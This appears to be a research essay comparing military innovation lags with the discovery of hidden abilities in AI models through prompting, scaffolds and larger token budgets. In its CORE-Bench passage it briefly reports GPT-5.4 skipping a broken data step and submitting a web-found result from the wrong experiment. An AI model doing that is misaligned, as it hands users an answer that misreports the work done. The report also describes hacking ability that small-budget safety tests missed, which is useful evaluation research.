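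Aircraft carriers fit their row of the table well. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China had worked at it for two decades and was only beginning to do it competently. A force that cannot meet the demands can look for a counter, join an alliance or stay neutral. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* reports that far more countries have answered the carrier with submarines and antiship missiles than with carriers of their own.

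Horowitz's theory begins at what the book calls the *demonstration point*, when a first user's actions make an innovation's full potential reasonably well known. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. The theory therefore predicts how an innovation spreads after that point, but not how long the first user needs to learn to use it, although the same organizational obstacles probably slow that learning too.

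The delays for tanks and guided bombs give Horowitz's theory mixed support. Campaigns with guided bombs needed both money and reorganization, and they spread slowly, as the theory predicts. But German armored warfare also required extensive reorganization, and Germany's main enemies, who were fighting for survival, soon mastered it. That is closer to Posen's explanation. Horowitz treats threats as a background condition rather than one of the two main causes.

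*Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, also centers its criticism on threats. North Korea is one of the world's poorest countries and still built nuclear weapons, while South Korea, which could better afford them, gave up its program once it had American protection. The review also argues that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capital, which makes it tempting to infer from a force's success that it had enough. It also questions age as a measure of organizational capital, since an old organization may have survived because it adapts well.

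Andrea and Mauro Gilli raise a similar objection in an exchange with Horowitz published by H-Diplo/ISSF. They think a terrorist group's size is a better measure of its rigidity than its age. In *The spread of military innovations* (Gilli and Gilli, 2014), they also dispute that suicide terrorism supports the theory.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants to forecast with the theory. The theory still helps distinguish whether a force can afford a tool from whether it can reorganize to use it, two questions that people often confuse.

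### Apaches and Shadows, 2006 to 2025

The US Army could afford to pair crewed helicopters with drones and saw early on that the combination could work. In 2006 its 25th Combat Aviation Brigade went to Iraq, where Apache attack helicopters worked with the drones of Task Force ODIN to find and destroy roadside bombs and important targets. According to A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, missions succeeded 80 percent of the time when the aircraft operated alone and up to 95 percent when they worked as a team (Steckler, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, 2026).

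Ball defines success as killing the enemy without American casualties. If the figures are right, teaming cut failures from one mission in five to as few as one in twenty. But the figures come from the commander's own account, not a controlled trial, and the teams may have flown the more promising missions.

Ball passed the lessons on to Army leaders, but the Army did not put helicopters and drones under one command until eight years later. From 2014 it formed squadrons that combined Apaches with the RQ-7 Shadow, an unarmed drone. After spending hundreds of millions of dollars, it ended the effort in 2025 and retired the Shadow. *Army Aviation’s Wasted Decade* (2026), by Steckler, who served in these squadrons as an officer, blames cultural inertia, the practical difficulty of combining the two aircraft, and a lack of honest feedback.

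The same evidence shows three kinds of bottleneck, each needing a different remedy. In an *organizational bottleneck*, a force's units, ranks, training and procedures do not fit the new way of working. In an *incentive bottleneck*, the people who would have to change are better off not changing. In a *learning bottleneck*, knowledge of what works does not reach the people who decide.

**Incentives** probably explain most of the eight-year wait and the choice of drone that followed. Ball blames "vested interests in maintaining the status quo." Helicopter pilots led Army aviation, and a larger role for drones threatened their budgets and standing. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation center, called teaming critical to how the Army would fight but argued against buying more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

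The Army also had a more immediate need for scouts, because it was retiring its old scout helicopter after at least three failed attempts to replace it, one of which had cost nearly $7 billion, according to War on the Rocks' *A Bleak Future for Army Aviation?*. The Shadow drone was a cheap and familiar way to give Apache pilots extra reconnaissance. The new squadrons got only this one aging model, in a supporting role, whereas Task Force ODIN had combined armed and unarmed drones and kept modifying them.

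**Organization** explains much of why the squadrons then struggled. Helicopter platoons had officers and warrant officers with long flight training. Enlisted soldiers with much less training and lower pay operated the drones, and the warrant officers who led them did not need to have flown one. The two groups trained in different states, Alabama and Arizona. The Army could have fixed these problems without new technology.

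But better organization would not have fixed the aircraft. The Shadow took too long to launch, could not fly in winds that Apaches handled routinely, needed a solid runway and was as loud as a lawnmower. A badly placed antenna also made it hard to use from the Apache's cockpit. So the Army had seen one combination succeed in Iraq and then tried to get the same result from a different one, rather than simply neglecting a working capability for eleven years.

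**Missing feedback** best explains why the program lasted so long. Steckler says the Shadow's limits were obvious from the start. But when middle-ranking officers questioned the project, their superiors blamed poor leadership or a lack of effort. Units reported progress because the Army promoted people who did. In 2021 Steckler's squadron won the Army's award for top aviation battalion, partly for its persistence with teaming. It had qualified Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, but only by arranging the exercise around what the Shadow could do.

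Some squadrons left their Shadow drones at home when they deployed. This was clear evidence of what the crews thought of them, but the Army did not stop until 2025. If it had acted on such evidence after two or three years, it could have spent most of the decade trying another drone or using drones differently.

The three bottlenecks made one another worse. The Army investigated a Shadow drone crash almost as thoroughly as a helicopter crash, even though the drone was far cheaper and had nobody aboard. This procedure discouraged crews from experimenting, so the Army learned less about what the drone could do. The procedure would have been easy to change, but someone first had to report that it was doing harm.

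Steckler is a critic of the program, and much of this account rests on his own experience and interviews. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, supports one important part of it. He told Steckler that infantry units valued the drone for watching the enemy while aviation units saw it as "just a liability," so its value to the army depended on which unit had it and what that unit wanted it to do.

The United States has not yet settled who should control drones. Congress considered creating a separate drone branch but left it out of the final bill. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, warns against treating drones either as an entirely separate arm or only as tools that help existing arms do what they already do. It argues that the Army made both mistakes between the world wars, with the airplane and the tank.

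### Can the cases decide between the theories?

The Apache and Shadow program fits nearly all of the theories. Rosen would point out that drone operators had no path to command, Kier that the branch defined itself by its pilots, and Horowitz that the innovation was affordable but required too much reorganization. Posen could add that no enemy threatened the United States enough to make politicians intervene. Each of these theories would have predicted a long delay, so the delay can't be used to decide which is right.

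American carrier aviation also fits more than one explanation. Rosen's school can claim it because Moffett built a career path for aviators, but civilians passed the law that reserved carrier commands for aviators, which supports Posen's explanation. Scholars of rivalry between services can point out that the navy was also trying to fend off Billy Mitchell, an Army general who wanted a single independent air force. The French army's defensive doctrine fits two explanations. Posen attributes it to French leaders' need to buy time until allies could help, while Kier attributes it to what officers believed about conscripts.

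Many scholars combine the four schools' theories. In a 1994 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, cited by Haelig, Captain Bradd Hayes compared several cases and found that no single theory dominated. Griffin, however, argues that the schools' reluctance to compete has held the field back. Even scholars who see cultural influence everywhere rarely treat culture as an independent cause. Combining all four schools can explain almost any delay afterward, but it gives a forecaster little basis for predicting one.

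Better tests would measure a force's organizational capital before anyone knew the outcome, or compare forces that had similar equipment. There are a few comparisons of the second kind, including France and Germany in 1940, and infantry and aviation units that used the Shadow drone. They are good evidence that organization matters apart from equipment, but they do not separate the effect of promotion paths from that of beliefs, because the two usually change together.

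Political leaders in Germany and Britain greatly sped up work that officers had already begun. Posen credits Hitler's support for the rise of Germany's armored divisions, but the army's secret tank school had opened four years before Hitler took power. The Royal Air Force had kept a separate command for the air defense of Britain since 1925, twelve years before Inskip insisted on fighters. A sudden threat can bring a neglected capability into use within a few years, as Posen expects, but in both countries this depended on people who had prepared before the threat arose.

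## What made some armed forces learn quickly?

The German army rewrote its methods of defense and retrained its troops in them within seven months in 1916 and 1917. A year later it did the same for attack in just over four months. Since 2022, Ukraine has cut the time it takes to test and approve a new drone from a year or two to as little as two weeks. Both countries were in wars that would be disastrous to lose, which removed many of the obstacles that slow a peacetime force. But each was slow to master some weapons under the same threat, so the threat can't be the only reason they learned quickly.

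### The German army, 1916 to 1918

In the summer of 1916, Britain and France attacked on the Somme with more artillery than the German army had ever faced. The German chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, insisted on holding the front trench, so commanders crowded men into the ground that Allied guns could hit most easily. At the height of the battle, a division needed relief within two weeks. In all, 96 divisions took part.

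This turnover helped spread ideas. German units had been writing reports on the lessons of each fight since 1914, but in January 1916 the high command forbade them to exchange reports it had not approved. The ban collapsed on the Somme because divisions about to go in wanted the latest advice from those coming out. By learning from one another, units developed a new way of defending that often departed from official doctrine. The historian Robert Foley calls this horizontal innovation in Defence in Depth's *Horizontal military innovation and lessons reports* (2015).

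In late August, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over the high command. *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981) describes how they turned the reports into doctrine. Ludendorff toured the front and demanded accurate information, "not a favorable report made to order." Hermann von Kuhl, the chief of staff of an army group, sent officers to watch battles and made them answer questionnaires when they returned. He also invited frontline officers to headquarters, where they were reluctant to talk at first. Only about a dozen staff officers handled operations on the western front, and Ludendorff credited two of them, a colonel and a captain, with writing the new manual.

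Under the new doctrine, a few troops held the front line while most waited farther back. Attackers would advance beyond the range of their own artillery, and German reserves would then strike them before they could dig in. The commander already fighting in a sector took charge of any reinforcements, even if their own commander outranked him, so nobody lost time asking for permission.

| Step | Defense | Attack |
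|---|---|---|
| High command starts work | September 8, 1916 | November 11, 1917 |
| Main manual published | December 1, 1916 (12 weeks) | January 11, 1918 (9 weeks) |
| First major battle | April 9, 1917 (18 weeks) | March 21, 1918 (10 weeks) |
| Total | 7 months | Just over 4 months |

The German high command kept revising its defensive manual while training people to use it. *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916–1917* (Cowan 2019) describes week-long courses that began in February 1917. Each took 60 to 100 officers, mostly from division and brigade staffs, who heard lectures, watched troops demonstrate the tactics, and proposed changes. A longer edition of the manual on March 1 included some of their feedback. When the Germans captured a French order explaining how the coming offensive would work, the instructors began teaching officers how to defeat it.

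By mid-April, however, the courses had reached only 500 to 600 officers. One division was still issuing orders based on the old tactics on March 28. When the British attacked at Arras on April 9, they broke into the German positions, partly because German commanders had kept their reserves too far back. The high command sent out the main lessons within three days. On April 11 a Bavarian division joined the same battle, fought in the new way, and suffered little more than a third of its losses on the Somme. By early May its commander was explaining the method to about 1,500 officers.

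Cowan warns against crediting the doctrine alone. The British infantry facing that division lacked skill, and good supply and intelligence also helped the Germans in 1917. The Germans still suffered six heavy local defeats between June and November, mostly because the British and French had learned to take a small piece of ground and hold it. In 1918, the German army repeated some mistakes it had corrected in 1917.

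The attack doctrine also used ideas that were years old. From August 1915, Captain Willy Rohr had been training small assault groups that carried grenades, machine guns and flamethrowers, and by December he was teaching other units. On the eastern front, Georg Bruchmüller had developed short, sudden bombardments by the spring of 1916. A French captain, André Laffargue, had written a pamphlet about deep surprise attacks after leading an assault in May 1915. The French army circulated it for information only, but the Germans captured a copy in 1916, translated it at once and gave it to their troops.

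In the winter of 1917–18, the high command combined these methods and retrained the units that would attack. A Captain Pulkowsky taught about 6,000 officers and sergeants to aim guns accurately without firing ranging shots, which would have given the attack away. Several headquarters insisted that this was impossible, so the artillery school tested the method extensively before the army adopted it. On March 21, 1918, the Germans took about 140 square miles, more than the 98 that the British and French had taken in 140 days on the Somme.

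The "four months" therefore covers only the last part of the learning. If we count from Rohr's first successes in 1915, the learning lag for attack was more than two years. For defense, it was about a year and a half, counting from October 1915, when the high command told units to build at least two positions. Both lags are still far shorter than the five to eleven years for tanks, carriers and guided bombs.

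Lupfer thinks the Germans learned more from the Somme than the British did. But Philpott and Boff, in *Transforming War, 1914–1918*, argue that the French, German and British armies all changed rapidly, each in its own way. If so, constant fighting may have mattered more than anything special about the German army. The Germans did have one advantage, because they had already developed their system of reports in peacetime to learn from maneuvers.

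### Small drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's use of small drones also began with the people who needed them. Greco notes that individual units and civilian hobbyists bought, built and modified whatever they could, without waiting for general headquarters to decide. Hobby drones had been on sale for years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so the basic equipment was already available.

The defense analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that early first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera, met resistance at the highest levels because they looked too low-tech. Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable later met the same resistance, and Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame these doubts.

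These drones use a cable instead of a radio link to the pilot because each side had learned to jam the other's radio links. Some developers are also trying software that keeps a drone flying toward its target after it loses contact. The time between a countermeasure and the response to it varies, but a drone that spent two years in testing would probably meet defenses that its designers had never seen.

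This is one reason Ukraine could accept such short tests. Another is that its drones are cheap enough to abandon. A soldier told Steckler that if a drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." Ukraine makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and in October 2025 it said it was using about 9,000 a day. That produces more than a hundred times as many results each day as the US Air Force's entire 1968 trial of laser-guided bombs, although someone still has to collect the results and pass them on.

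Training a drone pilot takes longer than approving a drone. Soldiers say a new pilot needs roughly three months to become minimally effective, while the fastest approvals take about two weeks. One analyst estimates that at least 80 percent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, in a system with over thirty training centers. So if a new type of drone requires new skills, a unit will not be able to use it effectively as soon as it is approved.

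### Testing the conditions

Germany and Ukraine received evidence from the front every day. They could try a method in a few units and drop it if it failed. Somebody had the authority to change procedures, and the enemy made the need for change obvious. None of these conditions guarantees fast learning by itself, because each has also existed where learning was slow or failed.

Even in Ukraine, a **visible threat** did not always make learning fast. In May 2023 the United States agreed that Ukraine should get F-16 fighter jets, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024. Ukraine then took several more months, and had crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently and they had a real effect on the battlefield. Part of the delay was the wait for deliveries. But fighter pilots also have far more to learn than drone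 pilots, and a mistake can kill the pilot and destroy an aircraft that Ukraine can't easily replace.

Armed forces can also field weapons quickly when their country's survival isn't threatened. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, an American company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS. US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later. The company had reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed drone, which other countries had already shown to work. But LUCAS is evidence of quick buying more than quick learning, since forces first fly a drone in combat well before they can use it effectively.

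**Frequent feedback** did not help the French general Robert Nivelle. He had retaken ground at Verdun in 1916 with fast, carefully prepared attacks, and was convinced that the method would work on any scale. As commander in chief he tolerated no skepticism, and his headquarters ignored reports of the new German defenses. According to a British liaison officer, headquarters most approved of the subordinates who made the most optimistic predictions. Nivelle kept to his plan even after learning that the Germans had captured it. The offensive of April 1917 failed so badly that many French soldiers refused orders.

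The US Army could **fail cheaply** with the Shadow drone, but its crash investigations and promotions discouraged experiments and honest reports, because a failure that cost little money could still harm the person who had to report it.

Ludendorff had the authority to develop tanks. In October 1916, the German First Army recommended that Germany build its own, but he preferred to spend scarce resources on trucks, and the offensives of 1918 included only a few tanks. Lupfer thinks Ludendorff probably underestimated them. Still, the choice was not obviously foolish, because the March offensive stalled partly for lack of transport.

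In the fast cases, bad news reached someone who could act on it and had little to lose by admitting that the old method had failed. Ludendorff had not designed the rigid defense, so he lost nothing by criticizing it. He also tolerated criticism of its replacement. When Colonel Fritz von Lossberg objected that the new manual let frontline troops retreat too easily, Ludendorff circulated the objections, and after the defeat at Arras he sent Lossberg to repair the defenses there. Lupfer admires this openness, but Cowan points out that it also left the army with contradictory official documents on whether troops could withdraw.

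Too much feedback also caused trouble. By June 1917 German units were complaining that they were getting too many reports. The high command restricted direct exchanges and said it would summarize the most useful reports itself, which partly restored the control that had collapsed on the Somme. Free exchange had helped units find a better method, but infantry, artillery and aircraft could fight together only if everyone used the same one.

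This makes some of the conditions more useful for forecasting than others. An observer can find out in advance what a force loses when a trial fails and how long it takes to train a person. It is much harder to predict whether a commander will listen to unwelcome reports. In December 1916, Nivelle was a successful innovator with recent combat experience, and few outsiders could have guessed how he would treat such reports.

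### The price of haste

The M-16 rifle shows what can go wrong when a force sends out new equipment before learning how to support it. The US Army of the early 1960s valued long-range marksmanship and resisted the lighter rifle, and this resistance cut short its normal development. The Army then sent the rifle to Vietnam in large numbers. According to HistoryNet, soldiers received no cleaning kits designed for the weapon, and the first cleaning instructions came only in mid-1967. The chambers had no chrome lining, so they corroded quickly in the humid climate.

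The ammunition was also wrong for the M-16, and TIME's *Defense Powder Pains* identifies its powder as the root of the trouble. Du Pont could not mass-produce the original powder to the standard the rifle needed, and from 1964 another company supplied most of the ammunition with a different powder. Rifles jammed in combat, and many soldiers died unable to return fire. The Defense Department eventually ordered changes to every M-16, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. A congressional investigation found near-criminal negligence by the Army and the manufacturer, Colt.

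The Army's earlier resistance to the rifle was to blame as well as its haste. It had resisted the rifle when it had time to test it properly, then hurried once troops needed it. More testing before the war might have shortened the whole process. Haste can even cause delay. The manufacturer of THAAD, an American missile defense system, blamed years of failed tests in the 1990s partly on rushed development, and the Army did not field the system until 2008, sixteen years after the contract.

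Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, studies when radical change in how an army fights can make it less effective, as the Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025) explains. Kuo argues that a service without enough resources to meet its commitments may gamble on a new way of fighting and give up older capabilities to free resources for it. If the gamble fails, its troops have to relearn the old methods in combat.

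Kuo's cases include British armored warfare and the US Army's reorganization for the nuclear battlefield in the 1950s. Between the world wars, British reformers put so much faith in the tank that they neglected the infantry and artillery that should have fought beside it, and British armored units suffered for it in the North African desert. Neither change was especially fast, so Kuo's argument is more about what a force gives up than about speed. A force that tries cheap drones can go back to its artillery if the drones work poorly, but not if it has already disbanded the artillery.

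The German army also gambled in 1918. It had to attack before American troops arrived in strength. It could prepare only 56 of its 192 divisions as attack divisions, which received better rations and more equipment. Their leading units had orders to keep going without relief. The new tactics won ground but never achieved the decisive breakthrough the high command wanted, and by August the army had worn out its best troops.

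### How much can war speed up?

Steckler argues that a total war against an equal opponent would reduce most, but not all, of the barriers to new military technology. Ukraine's experience supports this. Approval times fell sharply and skeptical leaders yielded, but pilots still need months of training and the country still depends on Chinese parts. Ukrainian units also sometimes jam their own drones because radio frequencies at the front are crowded. Urgency can speed up approvals much more than it can speed up training or factory construction.

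Smaller wars do less to speed up learning. The war in Iraq did not lead the US Army to put helicopters and drones under one command any sooner. The war in Vietnam led the Army to issue the M-16 quickly, but without cleaning kits. In both wars, troops in the field faced urgent problems, but the Army at home did not face defeat.

Steckler's claim about a future war between the United States and China is a forecast, and Ukraine is an imperfect guide to such a war. Ukraine began with cheap labor and easy access to Chinese components, while American rules limit the use of those components in weapons. Steckler therefore warns that it may be too late to redesign doctrine and training once a major war begins.

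In the First World War, the German army had time to learn because the front barely moved. It could run schools behind the lines, and it did most of its retraining in winter, when the fighting slowed. The French army of 1940 had only about six weeks between the German attack and the armistice.

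## How much can existing AI models do before anyone finds out?

Armies at war learned quickly partly because every battle tested their methods. Anyone with access to an AI model can test a new way of using it in an afternoon, so people should discover what a model can do much faster than armies discovered what new weapons could do. In the cases researchers can date, discovery took from about a week to at most two years, compared with one to ten years for tanks, carriers and guided bombs. These figures leave out any abilities that nobody has found yet.

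### How ability stays hidden in a finished model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training and then leaves fixed. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time, doing about the same amount of calculation for each. If it has to answer a long arithmetic problem immediately, it can do only a little calculation first. If an instruction gets it to write down the steps, it can use each one in calculating the next, and so does more calculation on the problem with the same weights.

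Tools and scaffolding remove other limits. A bare model only turns input text into output text, so it can't run a program, see the error message and try again. Software that runs the program and passes the message back lets the model try to fix its mistake. A model that uses tools like this over many steps is an *agent*. With a larger token budget, an agent can make more attempts and check them. A team of agents can divide a job that is too long for one.

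Light further training can also bring out an ability. OpenAI researchers used about 6,200 human demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates that this took about 0.01 percent of the computing used in the original training. Using the browser was a new skill, but the model must already have had most of the reading and writing ability the task required.

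### "Let's think step by step"

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) brought out one of the best-known hidden abilities of language models by starting each answer to a reasoning problem with "Let's think step by step." They then had the same model extract a final answer from what it had written. With one version of GPT-3, accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, a more difficult set. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts.

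The phrase did not help on every test. On one test of common sense, accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. Some low scores also had little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored either 12.7 or 54.3 percent without the phrase, depending only on how the researchers asked for the final answer. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the lower score is mostly due to the model not answering in the expected form.

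The discovery lag was at most two years, counting from GPT-3's release in 2020. For the version with the large gains, it was less than a year, because that version had training data from as late as June 2021 and Kojima and colleagues tested it in April and May 2022. Other researchers had also begun getting models to write out intermediate results in 2021, so part of the discovery predates those tests.

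### Expressing the gain as training compute

A rise of ten points on an arithmetic test is hard to compare with a rise of ten points on a coding test. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more computing a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the new method. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, without the method.
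2. Measure the higher performance *p\** that the method produces with the same amount of training.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model would need to reach *p\** without the method.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Step-by-step prompting improved the performance of a PaLM model with 62 billion weights on GSM8K more than scaling it to 540 billion weights would have. Google trained both sizes on 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the smaller model's training compute, *C*, is about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, and the compute needed to match the improvement by scaling, *C′*, is at least 2.5 × 10²⁴. The gain is therefore at least about 9. The prompting required no extra training, but each answer took up to ten times as much compute.

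Most of the methods in the study had gains above 5, and further training, where a method needed it, typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. But a gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. One small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translator had a gain above 20 on tests of facts and math, but no significant gain in translation.

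The measure also fails when a bare model cannot do a task at all, such as running chemistry experiments, because there is then no sensible *C′* to estimate. It therefore misses some of the most important effects of scaffolding. The study also relied on other researchers' published results, and its own check of step-by-step prompting on more recent models found smaller gains. These limits matter because forecasters have since used the idea as a general growth rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, considers adding a "purported" threefold gain every year from such methods, which would raise its estimate of yearly growth in effective training compute from 25-fold to 75-fold.

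### The same model, tested twice

Retesting a model without changing its weights shows how much the first test missed. Researchers at Princeton University unexpectedly got such a comparison with CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to install the software behind a published paper, run the code and answer questions about the results. They had been using their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, about a week after they released a score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later compared several scaffolds on a corrected version of the test in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*.

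The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, varied the token budget instead. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the results as a *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Model and test | First setup | Second setup | Time between tests | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench | 42% with CORE-Agent | 78% with Claude Code | About a week | None |
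| GPT-5 on CORE-Bench | 27% (best original score) | 85% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold | Up to 10 months | Corrected test |
| GPT-5.4 on the corrected CORE-Bench | 51% with CORE-Agent | 95% with Codex CLI | Same study | None |
| Leading models on AISI's hacking tasks | About 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours with 50 million tokens | Same study | None |

Opus 4.5's score later rose from 78 to 95 percent when the researchers fixed grading errors and dropped an impossible task. About two thirds of the total improvement came from the scaffold and one third from better grading.

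GPT-5's improvement is harder to interpret, because corrections to the test or changes to CORE-Agent itself could explain much of it. Opus 4.5, run with CORE-Agent both times, went from 42 percent on the original test to 82 percent on the corrected one. So GPT-5's improvement doesn't prove that the first tests, on the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, missed two thirds of what the model could do.

The GPT-5.4 comparison does not have this problem, and Nadgir and colleagues examined what went wrong in individual runs. In one task, CORE-Agent had left the model with links to a data folder that did not exist. Instead of repairing the links, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. With Codex CLI it had the data, and when the program crashed, it found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer. On every one of the 39 tasks, GPT-5.4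 and Opus 4.5 each got the right answer with at least one scaffold. Some of that is luck, since several attempts are more likely to succeed than one, but it suggests that few of the failures were due to firm limits of the models.

A popular scaffold doesn't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on CORE-Bench and by about 10 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. But *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, found no significant difference between Claude Code and a very simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR also gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens, and the result barely changed. The most likely explanation is that METR's simple loop already worked well,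 while CORE-Agent hindered some models. Much of the apparent gain from a good scaffold may therefore come from replacing a bad one.

Larger token budgets also help with some tasks and not others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at the usual budgets and at much larger ones. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. They rose by only 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro, where the usual budget was already large, and on HealthBench, a medical test where the budget was raised about 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

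These gains are partly due to generous scoring. A model could submit up to 999 answers and get credit if any was right, and in half the runs the researchers told it whether each answer was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. In ordinary use somebody has to recognize the right answer, so some of this ability would remain hard to use. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems.

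The hacking results are more worrying because an agent can usually detect when it has broken in. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* showed that models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average. The models that benefited most were released from November 2025 onward, so the discovery lag was about four months. During that time, a safety test with an ordinary budget would have underestimated them.

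### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but a computer can check a proof only after someone has rewritten it with every step spelled out. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard leads a project to do this, which has five years of funding, according to *Prove2Me* (2026). The agents took 11 days, generated about six billion tokens, and wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean.

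The agents' first attempts failed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that they made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me kept a map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next. It also stored a plain-language description of every theorem, so agents could find and reuse one another's work, and separated statements from proofs to make checking faster.

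The failed attempts show that the model alone was not enough, at least as the agents first used it. Only about 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final proof came from those attempts. The organization around the agents therefore mattered a great deal, but we can't say what share of the result it contributed. The agents did not finish the proof without Prove2Me, and a much weaker model would probably have failed even with it. A fair test would run an older model on Prove2Me, and give the newer model as much time and computing power without it. The agents also built on other people's work, including a simplified version of Wiles's proof and a large library of theorems already in Lean. Peng gave the agents brief, occasional instructions.

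A cheaper project needed simpler coordination. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that shared one body of code. For $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line program that translates the Linux operating system's source code into a form computers can run.

OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 point the other way. An unreleased model solved or made substantial progress on 372 open problems, and OpenAI said almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, which is too little to pay for the teams of 10,000 agents behind some earlier results. The model made progress on about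 one in eleven of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. A large team of agents might have solved more of the rest, but the successes show that a better model can do without much of the organization that earlier models needed.

### When new models make the methods unnecessary

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, so users no longer have to ask for it. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three generations of OpenAI models on GSM8K. A simple step-by-step prompt added five points for the two older models and two for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored lower with a more elaborate prompt, the best one for the older models, than with the simple one. These figures exaggerate the change somewhat, because GPT-5 scored 97 percent with no special prompt and had almost no room to improve.

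Giving models information about the task still helps, though general advice such as "think step by step" has lost most of its value. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested whether agents could reuse data from neuroscience experiments. The researchers rewrote the instructions after seeing where agents had failed. The new instructions significantly improved performance, and so did switching to newer models.

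Whether better scaffolding helps stronger models less seems to depend on how hard the tasks are. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on a set of coding tasks ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent with different scaffolds, while those of Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6. *HarnessX* (2026) likewise found that automatic improvements to the scaffold helped weaker models more. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found this pattern only on easy tasks, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for the weakest of three Anthropic models and 3 for the strongest. On harder tasks, the gaps were 26 and 28 points. The scaffold may stop mattering once a task is easy for the model.

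Even when scaffolds reach similar scores, their costs may differ. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task with one scaffold as with another. A user with a limited budget would get much more done with the cheaper one.

Developers can build some methods into a model by training it on the results of using them, but this is harder with very long methods. In an experiment from *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), scaffolds that called a model five to seven times on a math problem did not clearly beat a single call. A scaffold that made 40 calls did, but its transcript was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times the model's context window, and so too long to train another model on.

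An organization that waits for the next model will therefore get some of today's hidden ability without learning anything, but the new model will have hidden abilities of its own. Until late 2025, extra tokens did little for most agents on hacking tasks, because the agents got stuck early. Newer models can keep going, so tests with a small token budget now miss more of their ability than they used to. AISI found that the time horizon of leading models on these tasks was growing about 60 percent faster when it measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

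Rapid replacement of models also makes discovery lags harder to measure, because researchers have little reason to find out what an old model could have done. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of solved problems do not show when models first became able to solve them. They tested five AI systems on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per system for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. Anyone can now run older models on the same problems with newer scaffolds. But $300 may be too little to show what even current models can do, since some of OpenAI's results may have cost up to three times as much.

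## How fast are armed forces learning to use AI?

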